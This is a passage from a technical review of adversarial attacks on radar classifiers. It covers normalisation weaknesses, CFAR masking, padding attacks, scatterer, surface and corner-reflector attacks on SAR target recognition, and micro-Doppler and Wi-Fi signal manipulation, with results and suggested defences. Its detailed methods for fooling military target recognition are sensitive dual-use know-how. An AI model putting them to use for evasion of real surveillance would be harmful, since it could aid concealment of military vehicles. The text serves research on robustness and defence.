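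These results need not conflict with the finding that making a successful scatterer much stronger reduces the fooling rate. That test kept the scatterer's position and shape fixed, while the search here could change both to suit the higher limit.

SMGAA's standard limit was chosen for the simulation, and real reflectors could exceed it. In this respect, the main fooling rates may understate how much an added reflector could affect a system that normalises by the maximum.

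### What other normalisation rules would do

A designer can choose among several rules, which respond quite differently to one very bright pixel. The table applies five of them to the four pixels from the earlier example, before and after the attacker adds 1.00 to the first:

| Rule | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the maximum | 1.00, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.00, 0.25, 0.10, 0.025 |
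| Min-max scaling | 1.00, 0.47, 0.16, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.23, 0.08, 0.00 |
| Divide by the second-brightest pixel, then clip | 1.00, 1.00, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Divide by the maximum, then take the logarithm over 40 dB | 1.00, 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Divide by a fixed value of 1, then clip | 1.00, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the darkest pixel's value from every pixel and divides by the difference between the brightest and darkest values. SAR images nearly always contain some pixels close to zero, so in practice this method is about as vulnerable as maximum normalisation.

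Percentile normalisation divides by a value that only a small share of pixels exceed, often 1%, and clips everything above it. Four pixels are too few for a percentile, so the table uses the second-brightest pixel to illustrate the principle. In an 88 by 88 image, 1% is 77 pixels. Peng and colleagues calculated that 99% of the energy of one adversarial scatterer falls on an average of 50 pixels, and that of three scatterers on 96. In the worst case, one scatterer would therefore move the dividing value from about the 78th-brightest pixel of the original image to about the 28th, which limits the dimming however strong the scatterer is. Three scatterers could occupy all 77 places and determine the dividing value. A lower percentile gives more protection but removes more information from clean images, because the clipped pixels are mostly the vehicle's brightest points and the classifier can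 no longer compare their strengths.

A logarithm turns division into subtraction. Halving a pixel's value after maximum normalisation lowers its logarithmic value by 6 dB, which is 0.15 on a scale that covers 40 dB. All three darker pixels in the table fall by this amount, so the contrast between them stays the same. If the scale has fixed limits instead of limits set by the image's maximum, they don't fall at all.

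Taking the logarithm of pixel values enlarges small differences between weak echoes. Adding 0.01 to a pixel of 0.01 raises its value on the 40 dB scale by 0.15, while adding 0.01 to a pixel of 1.00 raises it by only 0.002. An attacker who can make only faint changes therefore has more influence in the shadow and the clutter. The clutter also becomes a larger part of what the network learns from, which is a problem because networks already identify many MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them.

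A fixed scale divides every image by the same value, so one bright pixel can't affect the others. However, it doesn't remove ordinary variation in brightness. An echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance reduces it by 12 dB unless the processing corrects for this. A different amplifier setting has a similar effect. Without careful calibration, a fixed scale therefore exposes the classifier to the same dimming an attacker could cause, even when there is no attack. Maximum normalisation is popular because it removes these differences.

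Clipping also leaves the added scatterer in the image, as bright as the brightest point on the vehicle. SMGAA's main results all come from clipped images. A better normalisation rule can stop an attacker from dimming the vehicle, but the extra bright spot can still mislead the classifier.

### Evidence on clean radar data

Two recent studies measured how the treatment of very strong echoes during preprocessing affects performance when there is no attack. Both used range-Doppler maps, which show echo strength by distance and speed, rather than SAR images.

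In *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps*, Hinderer, Riese and colleagues (2026) recorded pedestrians in Stuttgart with a small 60 GHz radar and trained networks to reconstruct a detailed range-Doppler map from one with half the resolution in each direction. They ran a standard detector on the reconstructed and true maps and scored the overlap between the two sets of detections from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The overlap was 0.34 when the network worked with plain magnitudes, and 0.42 when it worked with either logarithms or magnitudes raised to the power 0.3.

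Most of the apparent advantage of logarithms came from the way the team measured errors during training. A network that received plain magnitudes also reached 0.42 when the team measured its errors on a logarithmic scale, but it reproduced the strongest echoes much less accurately. The power law gave the best balance, with almost the same overlap as logarithms and smaller errors on strong echoes. It would also soften the effect of a bright scatterer, because applying it after maximum normalisation turns a halving of the vehicle's magnitude into a loss of 19%.

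Hinderer and colleagues also tried min-max scaling with limits taken from the training data. These limits stay the same for every new map, so this is a form of fixed scaling. It made the results worse, though they report no figures. Their amplifier setting had already put the values in a suitable range, so the finding is weak evidence about data whose brightness varies more.

A compromise is to leave ordinary magnitudes alone and compress only the very large ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LCB-CV-UNET*, designed such a step for car radar. Up to a chosen limit w, a magnitude r stays as it is. Above the limit, it becomes

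w + ln(1 − w + r),

while the phase stays the same. With a limit of 10, a magnitude of 100 becomes 14.5 and one of 1,000 becomes 16.9. On simulated maps, the step raised the overall detection rate of three networks by between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. For fairly weak targets, 11 to 13 dB above the noise, the gain was about 5 points in the smallest network and 2 in the largest. The smallest network lost up to 2.4 points on very strong targets, and the larger ones lost almost nothing.

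Wang and colleagues also trained networks on maps with no strong targets. When tested on strong targets, these networks produced 11 to 19 times as many false alarms as networks trained on the full range. The smallest network detected 8% of targets at 30 dB and almost none at 50 dB or more. The strong echoes were outside the range the networks had learned, but nobody had optimised them to cause errors. A fixed scale without clipping would leave a SAR classifier open to a similar failure, so the clipping limit matters as much as the scaling constant.

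### Strong neighbours in the detection stage

The first stage of a recognition system can suffer from a related effect. To find candidate targets, radar systems commonly use constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection, which compares each cell with its surroundings. In the basic version, the detector averages the power of N reference cells in a ring around the cell under test and reports a target if that cell's power exceeds

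T = α · (average power of the reference cells), with α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

P is the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. The threshold rises and falls with the clutter level, so the rate stays roughly constant. The average excludes a few guard cells next to the tested cell because the target's own echo spreads into them.

*Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (Chrabot, 2026) uses a ring of 416 cells and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which gives α = 9.31. Suppose the clutter has an average power of 1 and a target has a power of 20. The threshold is 9.31, so the detector reports the target. If one of the reference cells contains an echo with a power of 10,000, the average rises to about 25 and the threshold to 233, so the detector misses the target. An echo with a power of about 480, or 27 dB above the clutter, is enough to hide it.

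The target's pixels keep their values here, unlike under maximum normalisation. The strong echo changes only the level that cells are compared with, and only for cells that have the echo in their ring. This masking can also happen without an attacker. Hinderer and colleagues note that the method assumes reference cells contain no other targets, which is not true in their recordings when several people are close together.

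A common remedy, order-statistic CFAR, ranks the reference cells by power and uses the value at a fixed rank instead of the average. With 416 cells, a designer might use the 312th-lowest value, three quarters of the way up. For the same false-alarm rate in even clutter, the multiplier is then about 6.8 and the threshold about 9.4. One strong echo shifts the ranking by a single place and raises the threshold by about half a per cent, whether its power is 500 or 10,000, so the target with a power of 20 stays visible. Percentile normalisation protects a classifier in the same way, because one extreme value barely changes a percentile.

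The protection ends when strong echoes fill more than the 104 cells above the chosen rank. Ranking also takes more computation than averaging and detects slightly fewer weak targets where the clutter is even. Any such change needs a check for extra detections as well as lost ones. In Chrabot's work on data compression, one setting preserved 91% of the original detections on one image but produced 15 times as many spurious ones as the test allowed.

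Whether masking would help someone attack a complete recognition system is an open question. The reflector that hides its neighbours is conspicuous, so the detector would probably still send that part of the scene to the classifier.

### Changing only the padding

Padding is filler that software adds to bring an input to the size a network expects. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, found that an attacker could change a network's answer by altering this filler alone. Their networks recognised six hand gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up, from low-power indoor radar data. Each input was a sequence of 50 range-Doppler maps, or frames. If a gesture took fewer frames, the software filled the remaining places with copies of the median frame of the whole dataset. The team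 chose this frame because it should not favour any gesture.

The attack begins with 50 copies of the median frame. For a gesture that lasts 30 frames, it attaches copies 31 to 50 as padding and calculates how changing their pixels would raise the score of a chosen wrong gesture. It then alters only the three padding frames it has changed least so far, and repeats. Without this restriction, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and worked unreliably. The attack never alters the frames that contain the gesture. The attacker can reuse the finished padding on other recordings without recalculating it.

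Ozbulak and colleagues tested three networks: a small convolutional one, a larger one and one with a memory for sequences. They compared the padding attack with a close relative of PGD that could change every frame. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the particular wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The ranges cover the different networks and pairs of networks:

| What the attacker has | Padding only: success (%) | All frames: success (%) |
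|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 74–84 | 100 |
| The same design, trained on other people | 51–73 | 13–79 |
| The same training data, but a different design | 28–63 | 28–38 |
| A different design, trained on other people | 25–41 | 19–30 |

When the attacker had the network itself, changing all frames worked better than the padding attack. The team says the padding attack can't exceed 80% because long gestures leave little or no padding to alter, but one of their results is 84%. Without access to the network, the padding attack was usually more successful.

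That comparison favours padding somewhat. Ozbulak and colleagues gave the other attack one second per recording because they assumed it had to work as the frames arrived, whereas the attacker could prepare the padding in advance. The padding attack also made larger changes overall. Against the small convolutional network, its typical total change (the square root of the summed squares) was 3.34, compared with 0.79 for the attack on all frames. This was still faint because it was spread over many pixels, with a largest change of about three grey levels out of 255. Even without an attack, the networks recognised only 67% to 74% of gestures in the test recordings.

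A separate experiment in the same work shows how easily a developer could overlook the problem. The team measured each frame's importance to a network by replacing frames one at a time with the median frame and recording how much the correct gesture's score changed. Padding frames are already identical to the median frame, so replacing them changes nothing and their measured importance is always zero. But the network still processes them like any other frames, and a suitable pattern in them can influence its output more than the gesture does.

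An attacker cannot carry out this attack with a reflector or radio signal, because the padding never passes through the radar. The attacker needs access to the data after the software has added the padding and before the network reads it. This makes the weakness easy to remove, because the system can generate the padding itself immediately before classification, or compare it with the known median frame and reject any input that differs. An intruder who could write to the data after that check could also alter the real frames, and attacks on the real frames succeeded every time on all three networks when the attacker had access to the network.

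## Attacks limited to what could exist on a real vehicle

An attacker without access to the victim's data can change only what the radar observes. SMGAA doesn't always stay within that limit, because it can put a bright point in the vehicle's shadow. Researchers have since designed attacks with stricter rules about where an added object can be or how a vehicle's surface can change. They have tested these attacks only in simulation, and each team simulates a different part of the process, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

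### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* introduced the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) in 2023. OTSA uses the same scattering formula as SMGAA but confines the scatterers to the vehicle. The paper gives three reasons. Little of the radar signal returns from a shadow, so an object there would barely show in the image. The shadow also moves and changes shape when the radar's viewing direction changes. Finally, objects fixed to the vehicle move with it. The last two reasons apply to future work, since the team tested OTSA only on stationary vehicles seen from a known direction.

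The search needs a gradient to follow, and a plain ban on positions outside the vehicle wouldn't supply one. OTSA therefore gives each scatterer a positioning score. If dⱼ is the distance in pixels from the scatterer to the j-th pixel of the vehicle, the score is

S = min(Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²), 0.5), with σ = 0.4.

Every vehicle pixel contributes a narrow bell curve (a Gaussian), and the cap of 0.5 flattens the top of the sum. The search then maximises

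(the network's loss) + 10 · (the mean score of the scatterers).

Inside the vehicle's outline the uncapped sum is above 0.5, so every position has the same score and only the loss affects where the scatterer moves. The sum drops below 0.5 about half a pixel beyond the centres of the outermost vehicle pixels, which is where those pixels end. At one pixel it is about 0.05, and at two it is practically zero. A scatterer that drifts just over the edge is therefore pulled back strongly, but one that jumps several pixels away is not pulled back at all. OTSA reduces that risk by starting every scatterer on the vehicle. It stops once all of them are on the vehicle and the network's confidence in the true class is low, for example below 10%.

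The team attacked eight convolutional networks and one graph neural network, which treats the image as a set of connected points. The test used 100 MSTAR images, ten per class, that all nine networks had classified correctly. For comparison, the team also ran the attack without the positioning score, as in SMGAA, and deleted any scatterer that ended up off the vehicle before classifying the image. OTSA had clearly higher success rates than this version with one, two and three scatterers.

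This comparison is unfair to the older attack because its search was not constrained by the rule. The search also tuned the scatterers to work together, so deleting one can weaken the effect of the others. If all of them are off the vehicle, deleting them restores the clean image, which the network classifies correctly. A fairer baseline would move each off-vehicle scatterer to the nearest vehicle pixel after every step, much as PGD pulls back pixels that have changed too much. The published comparison still shows that many of the older attack's successes depend on positions that OTSA forbids.

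Exact figures come from Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, a later paper by four of the five researchers. They list the accuracy of three networks on MSTAR, in per cent:

| Scatterers added | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| One | 47.7 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| Two | 15.5 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
| Three | 8.0 | 17.1 | 12.8 |

LConvNet is an enlarged AConvNet. The paper uses Bayesian versions of all three networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, to detect OTSA from the network's uncertainty. With three scatterers, AConvNet's accuracy is slightly below the 10% expected from guessing.

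If OTSA never corrects an existing mistake, AConvNet's accuracies correspond to fooling rates of 51%, 84% and 92%. SMGAA, which could also use the shadow, scored about nine points higher on an ordinary AConvNet with one scatterer, and about the same with two or three. On AlexNet, OTSA's equivalent rates are 57%, 77% and 82%, each about ten points below SMGAA's. The teams trained their networks differently, so small gaps mean little, but keeping scatterers on the vehicle doesn't seem to weaken the attack very much. That restriction alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the 2026 amplitude-modulation attack, which also keeps its scatterers on the vehicle, succeeded much less often.

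OTSA eliminates impossible echoes from the shadow on the ground, but it makes the phase problem worse because it places scatterers on the vehicle, where adding a simulated image to a finished one is least reliable. The outline also doesn't show which sides of the vehicle the radar can see. A scatterer inside the outline may be hidden behind a turret, and the two-dimensional formula doesn't include the height needed to determine this. The OTSA paper lists a three-dimensional model as future work.

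### Changing the surface of a simulated vehicle

*SAR-AE-SFP* changes how strongly the surface of a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle reflects radar, then simulates the radar image again from the changed model. The model consists of thousands of small flat faces. RaySAR, an open-source simulator, traces rays from the radar to these faces and back, so it accounts for parts of the vehicle that hide others. It also traces rays that bounce more than once.

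For each face, RaySAR calculates a mirror-like echo and a diffuse one with formulas from optics:

I_s = F_s (N · H)^(1/F_r) and I_d = F_d I (N · L)^F_b.

N is the direction in which the face points, L is the direction to the radar, H is the direction halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays, and I is the strength of the arriving signal. F_r describes roughness and F_b is a brightness factor. The attack leaves these alone and changes only F_s and F_d, which set the strength of the two echoes. It mixes each coefficient with that of the surrounding ground:

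F_new = (1 − w) F_vehicle + w F_ground.

The face has its own coefficient at w = 0 and the ground's at w = 1. If the vehicle's coefficient is 0.8 and the ground's is 0.2, w = 0.5 gives 0.5. The attack can therefore only make the vehicle more like its surroundings, which mostly weakens its echoes.

RaySAR isn't differentiable, so the attack estimates the gradient numerically. It raises w by 0.001 for one twentieth of the faces, simulates the images again and divides the change in the network's loss by 0.001. It then adjusts those faces and moves on to the next batch, for 25 rounds. The loss is averaged over 36 simulated views, taken every 10 degrees around the vehicle, so the attack produces a single surface for all of them.

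The team trained its classifiers on simulated images of vehicle types from MSTAR, with one image per degree at an elevation of 15 degrees. The classifiers recognised every clean test image. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, in per cent after random changes to the coefficients and after the attack:

| Vehicle | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 (self-propelled howitzer) | 88.89 | 2.78 |
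| BRDM-2 (scout car) | 100 | 0 |
| BTR-60 (armoured personnel carrier) | 100 | 100 |
| T-72 (tank) | 100 | 16.67 |
| ZIL-131 (truck) | 100 | 13.89 |
| ZSU-23-4 (anti-aircraft vehicle) | 100 | 80.56 |

The attack failed on every view of the BTR-60 and on 29 of 36 views of the ZSU-23-4. The team suggests that the BTR-60's outline and texture differ so much from the other vehicles' that the network rarely confuses it with them. Alternatively, the network might label most dimmed vehicles as BTR-60s, in which case a dimmed BTR-60 would keep its correct label. Counting how often the network gave each wrong label would help decide between these explanations. Either way, the success rate for one vehicle is a poor guide to the rate for another.

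The more detailed experiments all concern the T-72. After 25 rounds, the attack fooled eight convolutional networks on 58% to 100% of views, but a Vision Transformer on only 17% and a Swin Transformer on 31%. *SAR-SPA*, the journal version of the method, also found convolutional networks easier to fool than transformers. Stopping the search early may explain part of this gap, because the rate for the Swin Transformer rose to 56% after 50 rounds, although the rate for the Vision Transformer stayed at 17%.

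The team also tested the surface at every degree to see whether it worked between the 36 views. The mean fooling rate over the ten networks was 84.2% for the best 60-degree sector and 48.0% for the worst. An average over the full circle does not show this difference. The team thinks the camera's position in the simulation made the networks more sensitive in some directions.

The random changes in the table are a weak control because they can strengthen the contrast in some places and reduce it in others, whereas the attack dims the vehicle systematically. A better control would dim the whole vehicle evenly, by the same average amount as the attack does. If that fooled the networks nearly as often, it would mean that they can't recognise faint vehicles and that choosing the coefficients carefully adds little. This is plausible because the networks had seen each vehicle only at its normal strength.

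The Adversarial Attenuation Patch, published in 2026, also weakens echoes, but it attacks an object detector. A vehicle that the detector misses never reaches the classifier, so success against a detector isn't comparable with a fooling rate.

### Working back from altered echoes to a surface

*SAR-PATT* (2024), published in *Remote Sensing* and from the same university as SAR-AE-SFP, also uses RaySAR but works in the opposite order. It first determines which echoes would fool the network and then searches for a surface that would produce them.

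RaySAR outputs a list of scattering points, each with a position and an intensity. Turning this list into an image is differentiable, so the attack can use gradients to change the intensities until the network misclassifies the image. It keeps each intensity between 0 and 1 and discards very small changes, so that few points differ from the original. It then traces each altered point back to a face of the three-dimensional model and searches for the scattering coefficient that would give the intended intensity. A large face can contain several altered points that need different coefficients, in which case the attack uses the coefficient for the point with the largest change.

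The team tested its attacks on six convolutional networks, using simulated images of a car, a jeep and a van. For the car, the mean fooling rate was 99.02% when the attack changed the echoes directly and 97.87% when it changed the surface. For the jeep, the rates were 77.14% and 67.02%. The 97.87% in the paper's abstract is the mean for the car, the vehicle whose images fooled the networks most often. The fooling rate fell most for the van when the attack changed the surface instead of the echoes.

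The team attributes these differences to the number and size of the triangular faces in each vehicle's computer model. The car's model has the most faces, and they are fairly small. The jeep's model has the fewest, and on the van the attack altered large faces. This is a reason for caution, because whoever builds the model chooses how many faces it has. A finer model of the same jeep might well raise the fooling rate.

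The training data raise another doubt. The networks had to distinguish 13 classes, ten from measured MSTAR images and three, the ones under attack, simulated with RaySAR. Simulated and measured images look different overall, so a network may learn to separate the two groups on that basis alone. The attack would then need only to make the network mistake a simulated jeep for a simulated van. Making it mistake the jeep for a T-72, one of the measured classes, would be more impressive, but the fooling rate counts both errors equally.

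The attack also appears to compute a new surface for each view. Its algorithm takes a single camera position as input, and the team lists multi-view attacks as future work. In a robustness test, the fooling rates on ResNet-50 hardly changed when the team varied one viewing angle between 19 and 27 degrees and rotated the vehicles through a full circle in one-degree steps. If each view had its own surface, this shows that the attack can be repeated from any direction, but not that one vehicle could fool the radar from all of them. SAR-AE-SFP had lower fooling rates, but it was attempting the harder task.

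The altered echoes transferred much better between some networks than between others. Those computed on VGG-16 fooled the other five networks on an average of 77.5% of images. Those computed on ResNet-50 fooled SqueezeNet on 72.7% of images but ShuffleNetV2 on only 3.8%.

Neither RaySAR attack shows that a real material could have the chosen coefficients. *SAR-PATT* mentions absorbing materials and reflectors as possible means but tests neither. It also sets a goal of gathering the altered faces into fewer areas, because scattered ones would be hard to reproduce. Lemeire and colleagues note that RaySAR needs data on material properties, which are scarce. The optical formulas above also omit phase, so an attack that succeeds with them may fail in an image where echoes reinforce or cancel each other.

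### Reflectors that have to work from many directions

SAIPAS, the corner-reflector attack that Lemeire and colleagues first published in November 2025, simulates less than the RaySAR attacks. Only the added reflectors are simulated. The vehicles come from measured MSTAR images, and the classifiers were trained on such images. The attack is realistic in a different sense from OTSA, because it uses a specific object whose echo follows from its shape, but the reflectors can be placed on the ground near the vehicle as well as on it.

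The attack looks for one arrangement per vehicle type that works from many directions. It maximises the average loss over N views,

(1/N) Σₙ L(F(xₙ + rₙ), y),

where xₙ is the measured image from the n-th direction and rₙ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction. The views used in the search are about 10 degrees apart, and the remaining images test the result. For the 2S1 howitzer, the fooling rate was 72.9% on the views used in the search and 71.0% on the others, so the arrangement also worked between the sampled directions. With search views 90 degrees apart, the mean rate over all vehicles on AConvNet was still 37.0%, compared with 69.1% at the standard spacing.

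The attack's success rate depended heavily on the search method. The team gave four methods the same number of trials on the same problem. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the loss, reached 35.0%. Particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution, which both improve a group of candidate solutions, reached 48.1% and 48.6%. A genetic algorithm, which combines the better candidates, reached 63.6%, and tuning raised this to 69.1%. The network was equally vulnerable in each case, so the lower rates reflect only a weaker search.

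Another experiment supports this reading. The standard attack spaces the reflectors' directions evenly around the circle. When the team allowed each direction to vary freely, the rate fell from 69.1% to 47.3%, even though the search could still have found any of the evenly spaced arrangements. A better search might therefore exceed 69.1%, and testing a defence with a weak search would overstate how well the defence works.

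Reflectors optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Attacks computed on the other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool throughout.

The claim that the attack doesn't depend on viewing angle holds mainly for horizontal directions. MSTAR has images of seven of the ten vehicles at only two depression angles, 15 and 17 degrees, and of the other three at 30 and 45 degrees as well. All images of a vehicle type show the same physical scene, so the arrangement was never tested on a second T-72 or on different ground.

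The reflectors' strength is also an assumption. MSTAR images have an arbitrary brightness scale, so the team couldn't calculate how bright a reflector of a given size would look next to the vehicle. Instead, it set the peak brightness of a reflector facing the radar to half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. The fooling rate could change if the true ratio is different.

Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the radar's specifications and place and orient every reflector precisely. The search doesn't exclude positions that would block the vehicle's moving parts or sensors. The arrangement also loses its effect if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors.

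### How far simulated success carries over to measured images

For any of these attacks to work on a real radar, the altered vehicle must produce the image the simulator predicted, and the real classifier must react to it as the victim classifier did in simulation. OTSA and SAIPAS attack classifiers trained on measured data, so the main doubt is whether the vehicle would produce the predicted image. For SAR-AE-SFP, both conditions are in doubt.

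Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, argue that an attacker is unlikely to have either the victim's network or its training images, but could simulate images of their own vehicles. They used SAMPLE, a public collection of 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle types, each with a simulated counterpart from the same direction. As an attacker would, they trained a stand-in network on the simulated images and computed a pixel change for each one. They then added each change to the matching measured image and tested the results on eleven networks trained on measured data.

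The table gives mean success rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 stand-in, with the usual limit of 16/255 per pixel. In the middle column, the attacker could use measured images:

| Attack | Measured images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.9 | 25.0 |
| Translation-invariant attack | 78.7 | 42.5 |
| Cross-domain attack | 79.5 | 39.5 |
| Beyond ImageNet attack | 79.0 | 41.1 |
| Dominant feature attack | 47.5 | 28.2 |
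| Cosine similarity attack | 48.0 | 25.7 |

The translation-invariant attack is a variant of PGD designed to transfer better. The cross-domain and Beyond ImageNet attacks train a second network to generate the changes, and the last two apply one fixed pattern to every image. Without measured data, all six lost 41% to 52% of their success. They still did far better than random noise of the same strength, which caused errors on about 0.1% of images.

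The stand-in networks had themselves overfitted to the simulated images. All three recognised more than 99.9% of simulated images, but on measured images ResNet-18 recognised 66.5%, the deeper ResNet-34 58.3% and ConvNeXt, a newer design, 45.6%. Yet ConvNeXt was the best stand-in, with a PGD success rate of 39.0%, against 25.0% for ResNet-18 and 17.6% for ResNet-34. A network's accuracy on real images is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is for attacking other networks.

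Peng and colleagues then showed that an attacker can regain much of the lost success rate without any measured data. They fine-tuned each stand-in so that adding random noise to a simulated image hardly changed the direction of the loss gradient. They also smoothed the network's activation functions (the non-linear steps between its layers) and adjusted the weight of some internal connections. The idea is that a gradient that changes little under noise is more likely to stay similar between simulated and measured images. PGD's success rate rose from 25.0% to 47.4% with ResNet-18, from 17.6% to 46.1% with ResNet-34 and from 39.0% to 52.7% with ConvNeXt. The translation-invariant attack reached 58.3% with ConvNeXt.

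Working from simulation made the attack about half as effective for a naive attacker, but reduced its effectiveness much less for a careful one. However, the experiment somewhat favoured the attacker, because every measured image had a simulated counterpart from the same direction, and the directions covered only 70 degrees horizontally and three degrees vertically. The attacked classifiers had also been trained on the same measured images that the team later attacked, so their clean accuracy of nearly 100% doesn't show how well they would classify new images.

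These results don't justify halving the success rates reported for SAR-AE-SFP or SAR-PATT. Peng and colleagues wrote faint changes directly into the pixels of measured images, so the intended change was certain to reach the classifier. A reflector or a treated surface can't guarantee that, so a physical attack could lose success at that stage as well. On the other hand, a few strong echoes or a much fainter vehicle might carry over better than a faint pattern, because they don't depend on the fine detail of a network's gradient. The SAMPLE experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

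The papers proposing the scatterer, surface and reflector attacks do not compare predicted images of the attacked target with measured ones. The best-supported part of the predictions is the echo of a single corner reflector, which Lemeire and colleagues calculate with a 1995 method whose results agree closely with real measurements. There is no such check for a reflector mounted on or next to a vehicle.

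As of October 2026, no field test appears to have been published. In a revised version of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system and that the literature contains no validated test with a radar in flight. They call their own attack physical because it uses only changes that someone could in principle make to a scene, and the other papers use the word in much the same way.

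## Attacks on classifiers of movement, range profiles and radar signals

Nearly all the attacks so far have targeted classifiers of SAR images. Other radar classifiers use data that take less time to collect. Some recognise a movement, such as a fall, from how an echo's frequency changes over a few seconds. Others identify an aircraft from a single line of echo strengths, or classify the received signal without forming an image. PGD works on all these inputs because it needs only a network and its gradient. However, each type of input is derived from the radar signal differently, so the inputs differ in which of PGD's changes a real signal could cause.

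### Recognising movement from frequency shifts

An object approaching a radar at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ. At a wavelength λ of 5 centimetres, a body moving at 1 metre a second shifts the echo by 40 Hz, and a hand moving at 3 metres a second shifts it by 120 Hz. As limbs speed up and slow down, or rotor blades turn, their shifts form a pattern over time called a micro-Doppler signature.

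To make the pattern visible, software cuts the received signal s into short overlapping windows and takes the Fourier transform of each:

S(m, f) = Σₙ s[n] · w[n − mH] · exp(−j2πfn).

Here m is the window's index, H is the number of samples between the starts of consecutive windows, and w is a function that fades the signal out at both ends of the window. The result is a Doppler-time map, with time on one axis and speed on the other, and its magnitude is the spectrogram.

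Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, attacked two convolutional networks that classify such maps. They used 1,752 public recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking or falling, and kept a quarter for the final test. Each window was 64 samples long and overlapped the next by 48. They resized the maps to 128 by 128 values and gave the networks the real and imaginary parts as two channels. PGD ran for 20 steps and could change each value by up to 0.1.

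The team also trained the same networks on a different representation, the cadence-velocity diagram. This applies a further Fourier transform along the time axis, separately for each speed, and keeps only the magnitude:

C(ν, f) = |Σₘ S(m, f) · exp(−j2πνm)|.

The diagram is meant to show how often movement at each speed, such as the swing of an arm, repeats. If a movement begins d windows later but still fits into the recording, the delay multiplies the sum by exp(−j2πνd). This factor has magnitude 1, so the diagram stays the same.

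The table gives both networks' accuracy in per cent. Network A is the larger. For the time-shift test, the team delayed each recording by up to 20 steps of 4 or 8 milliseconds and used the worst result.

| Input | Training | Network | Unchanged | Time shift | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler-time map | Ordinary | A | 86 | 76 | 0 |
| Doppler-time map | Ordinary | B | 89 | 77 | 0 |
| Doppler-time map | Adversarial | A | 79 | 58 | 20 |
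| Doppler-time map | Adversarial | B | 84 | 78 | 40 |
| Cadence-velocity | Ordinary | A | 88 | 85 | 58 |
| Cadence-velocity | Ordinary | B | 85 | 86 | 27 |
| Cadence-velocity | Adversarial | A | 87 | 83 | 81 |
| Cadence-velocity | Adversarial | B | 87 | 86 | 80 |

The cadence-velocity networks resisted PGD much better and were about as accurate on unchanged recordings. Czerkawski and colleagues attribute this to discarding the phase, which prevents a network from learning details tied to a particular moment in the recording. Their transfer tests fit this explanation. With Doppler-time maps and ordinary training, adversarial examples computed on one network reduced the other's accuracy to about 40%, so both had apparently learned the same fragile features from the shared training data. With cadence-velocity diagrams, the accuracies stayed at 85% and 79%.

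It is uncertain how much of this advantage would survive a fairer test, because Czerkawski and colleagues don't state where PGD made its changes. It may have altered the Doppler-time map and calculated the gradient back through the second Fourier transform, or it may have altered the finished diagram directly. If it altered the diagram, the limit of 0.1 means something different for the two inputs. Unless the software rescales the transform, a ripple of 0.1 at one cadence through all 128 time steps of the map adds up to 12.8 in the diagram, so an attacker limited to 0.1 in the diagram would have far less freedom than one limited to 0.1 in the map. The same doubt applies to the transfer results, since weaker changes also transfer less.

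A fairer comparison would set one limit on changes to the raw signal s and calculate the gradient through the windows, both transforms and the network, all of which allow this. It would also exclude changes to the map that no signal could cause. With these windows, nearly every sample of s contributes to four neighbouring columns of the map, so an attacker who controls the signal can't change a single column alone, whereas PGD on the map can. For now, the cadence-velocity diagram is well supported as a remedy for shifts in time, but it remains a promising but unproven defence against attacks.

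It offers no obvious protection against shifts in speed, because it keeps the speed axis. Czerkawski and colleagues took a Doppler-time map of someone picking up an object and moved the whole pattern away from zero speed. Both networks then classified it as walking with high confidence. They had learned to recognise walking partly by its average speed, which suggests that an attacker could fool them without calculating any gradient.

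### Altering the transmitted signal

Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, attack a passive receiver that recognises people's movements from reflections of ordinary Wi-Fi. They add false frequency shifts to the signal before it reaches the person. The attacker has to control the transmitter, so an outsider couldn't use this attack against a conventional radar, which sends out its own signal.

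Wi-Fi sends data in frames, each spread over many narrow frequency channels. The receiver knows what the opening part of a frame should contain. It divides the received signal by this known content, and the remainder describes the path the signal took, including the reflection from the person. The attacker multiplies channel k of frame m by

exp(j2πf_s mT) · exp(−j2πf_k R_s/c),

where f_k is the channel's frequency and T is the symbol duration. The division doesn't remove this factor, so every echo seems to have an extra frequency shift f_s and an extra path length R_s. Ordinary data reception doesn't suffer, according to Loupa and colleagues, because the added shift is practically constant within each symbol.

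In one version, f_s is fixed at 100 Hz and R_s at 50 metres, which moves the entire signature to a different speed. For comparison, at 5 GHz, a person walking at 1.3 metres a second straight towards a side-by-side transmitter and receiver causes a shift of only 43 Hz. The other version draws new values for every frame, which spreads the echo over many frequencies and smears the traces of individual limbs.

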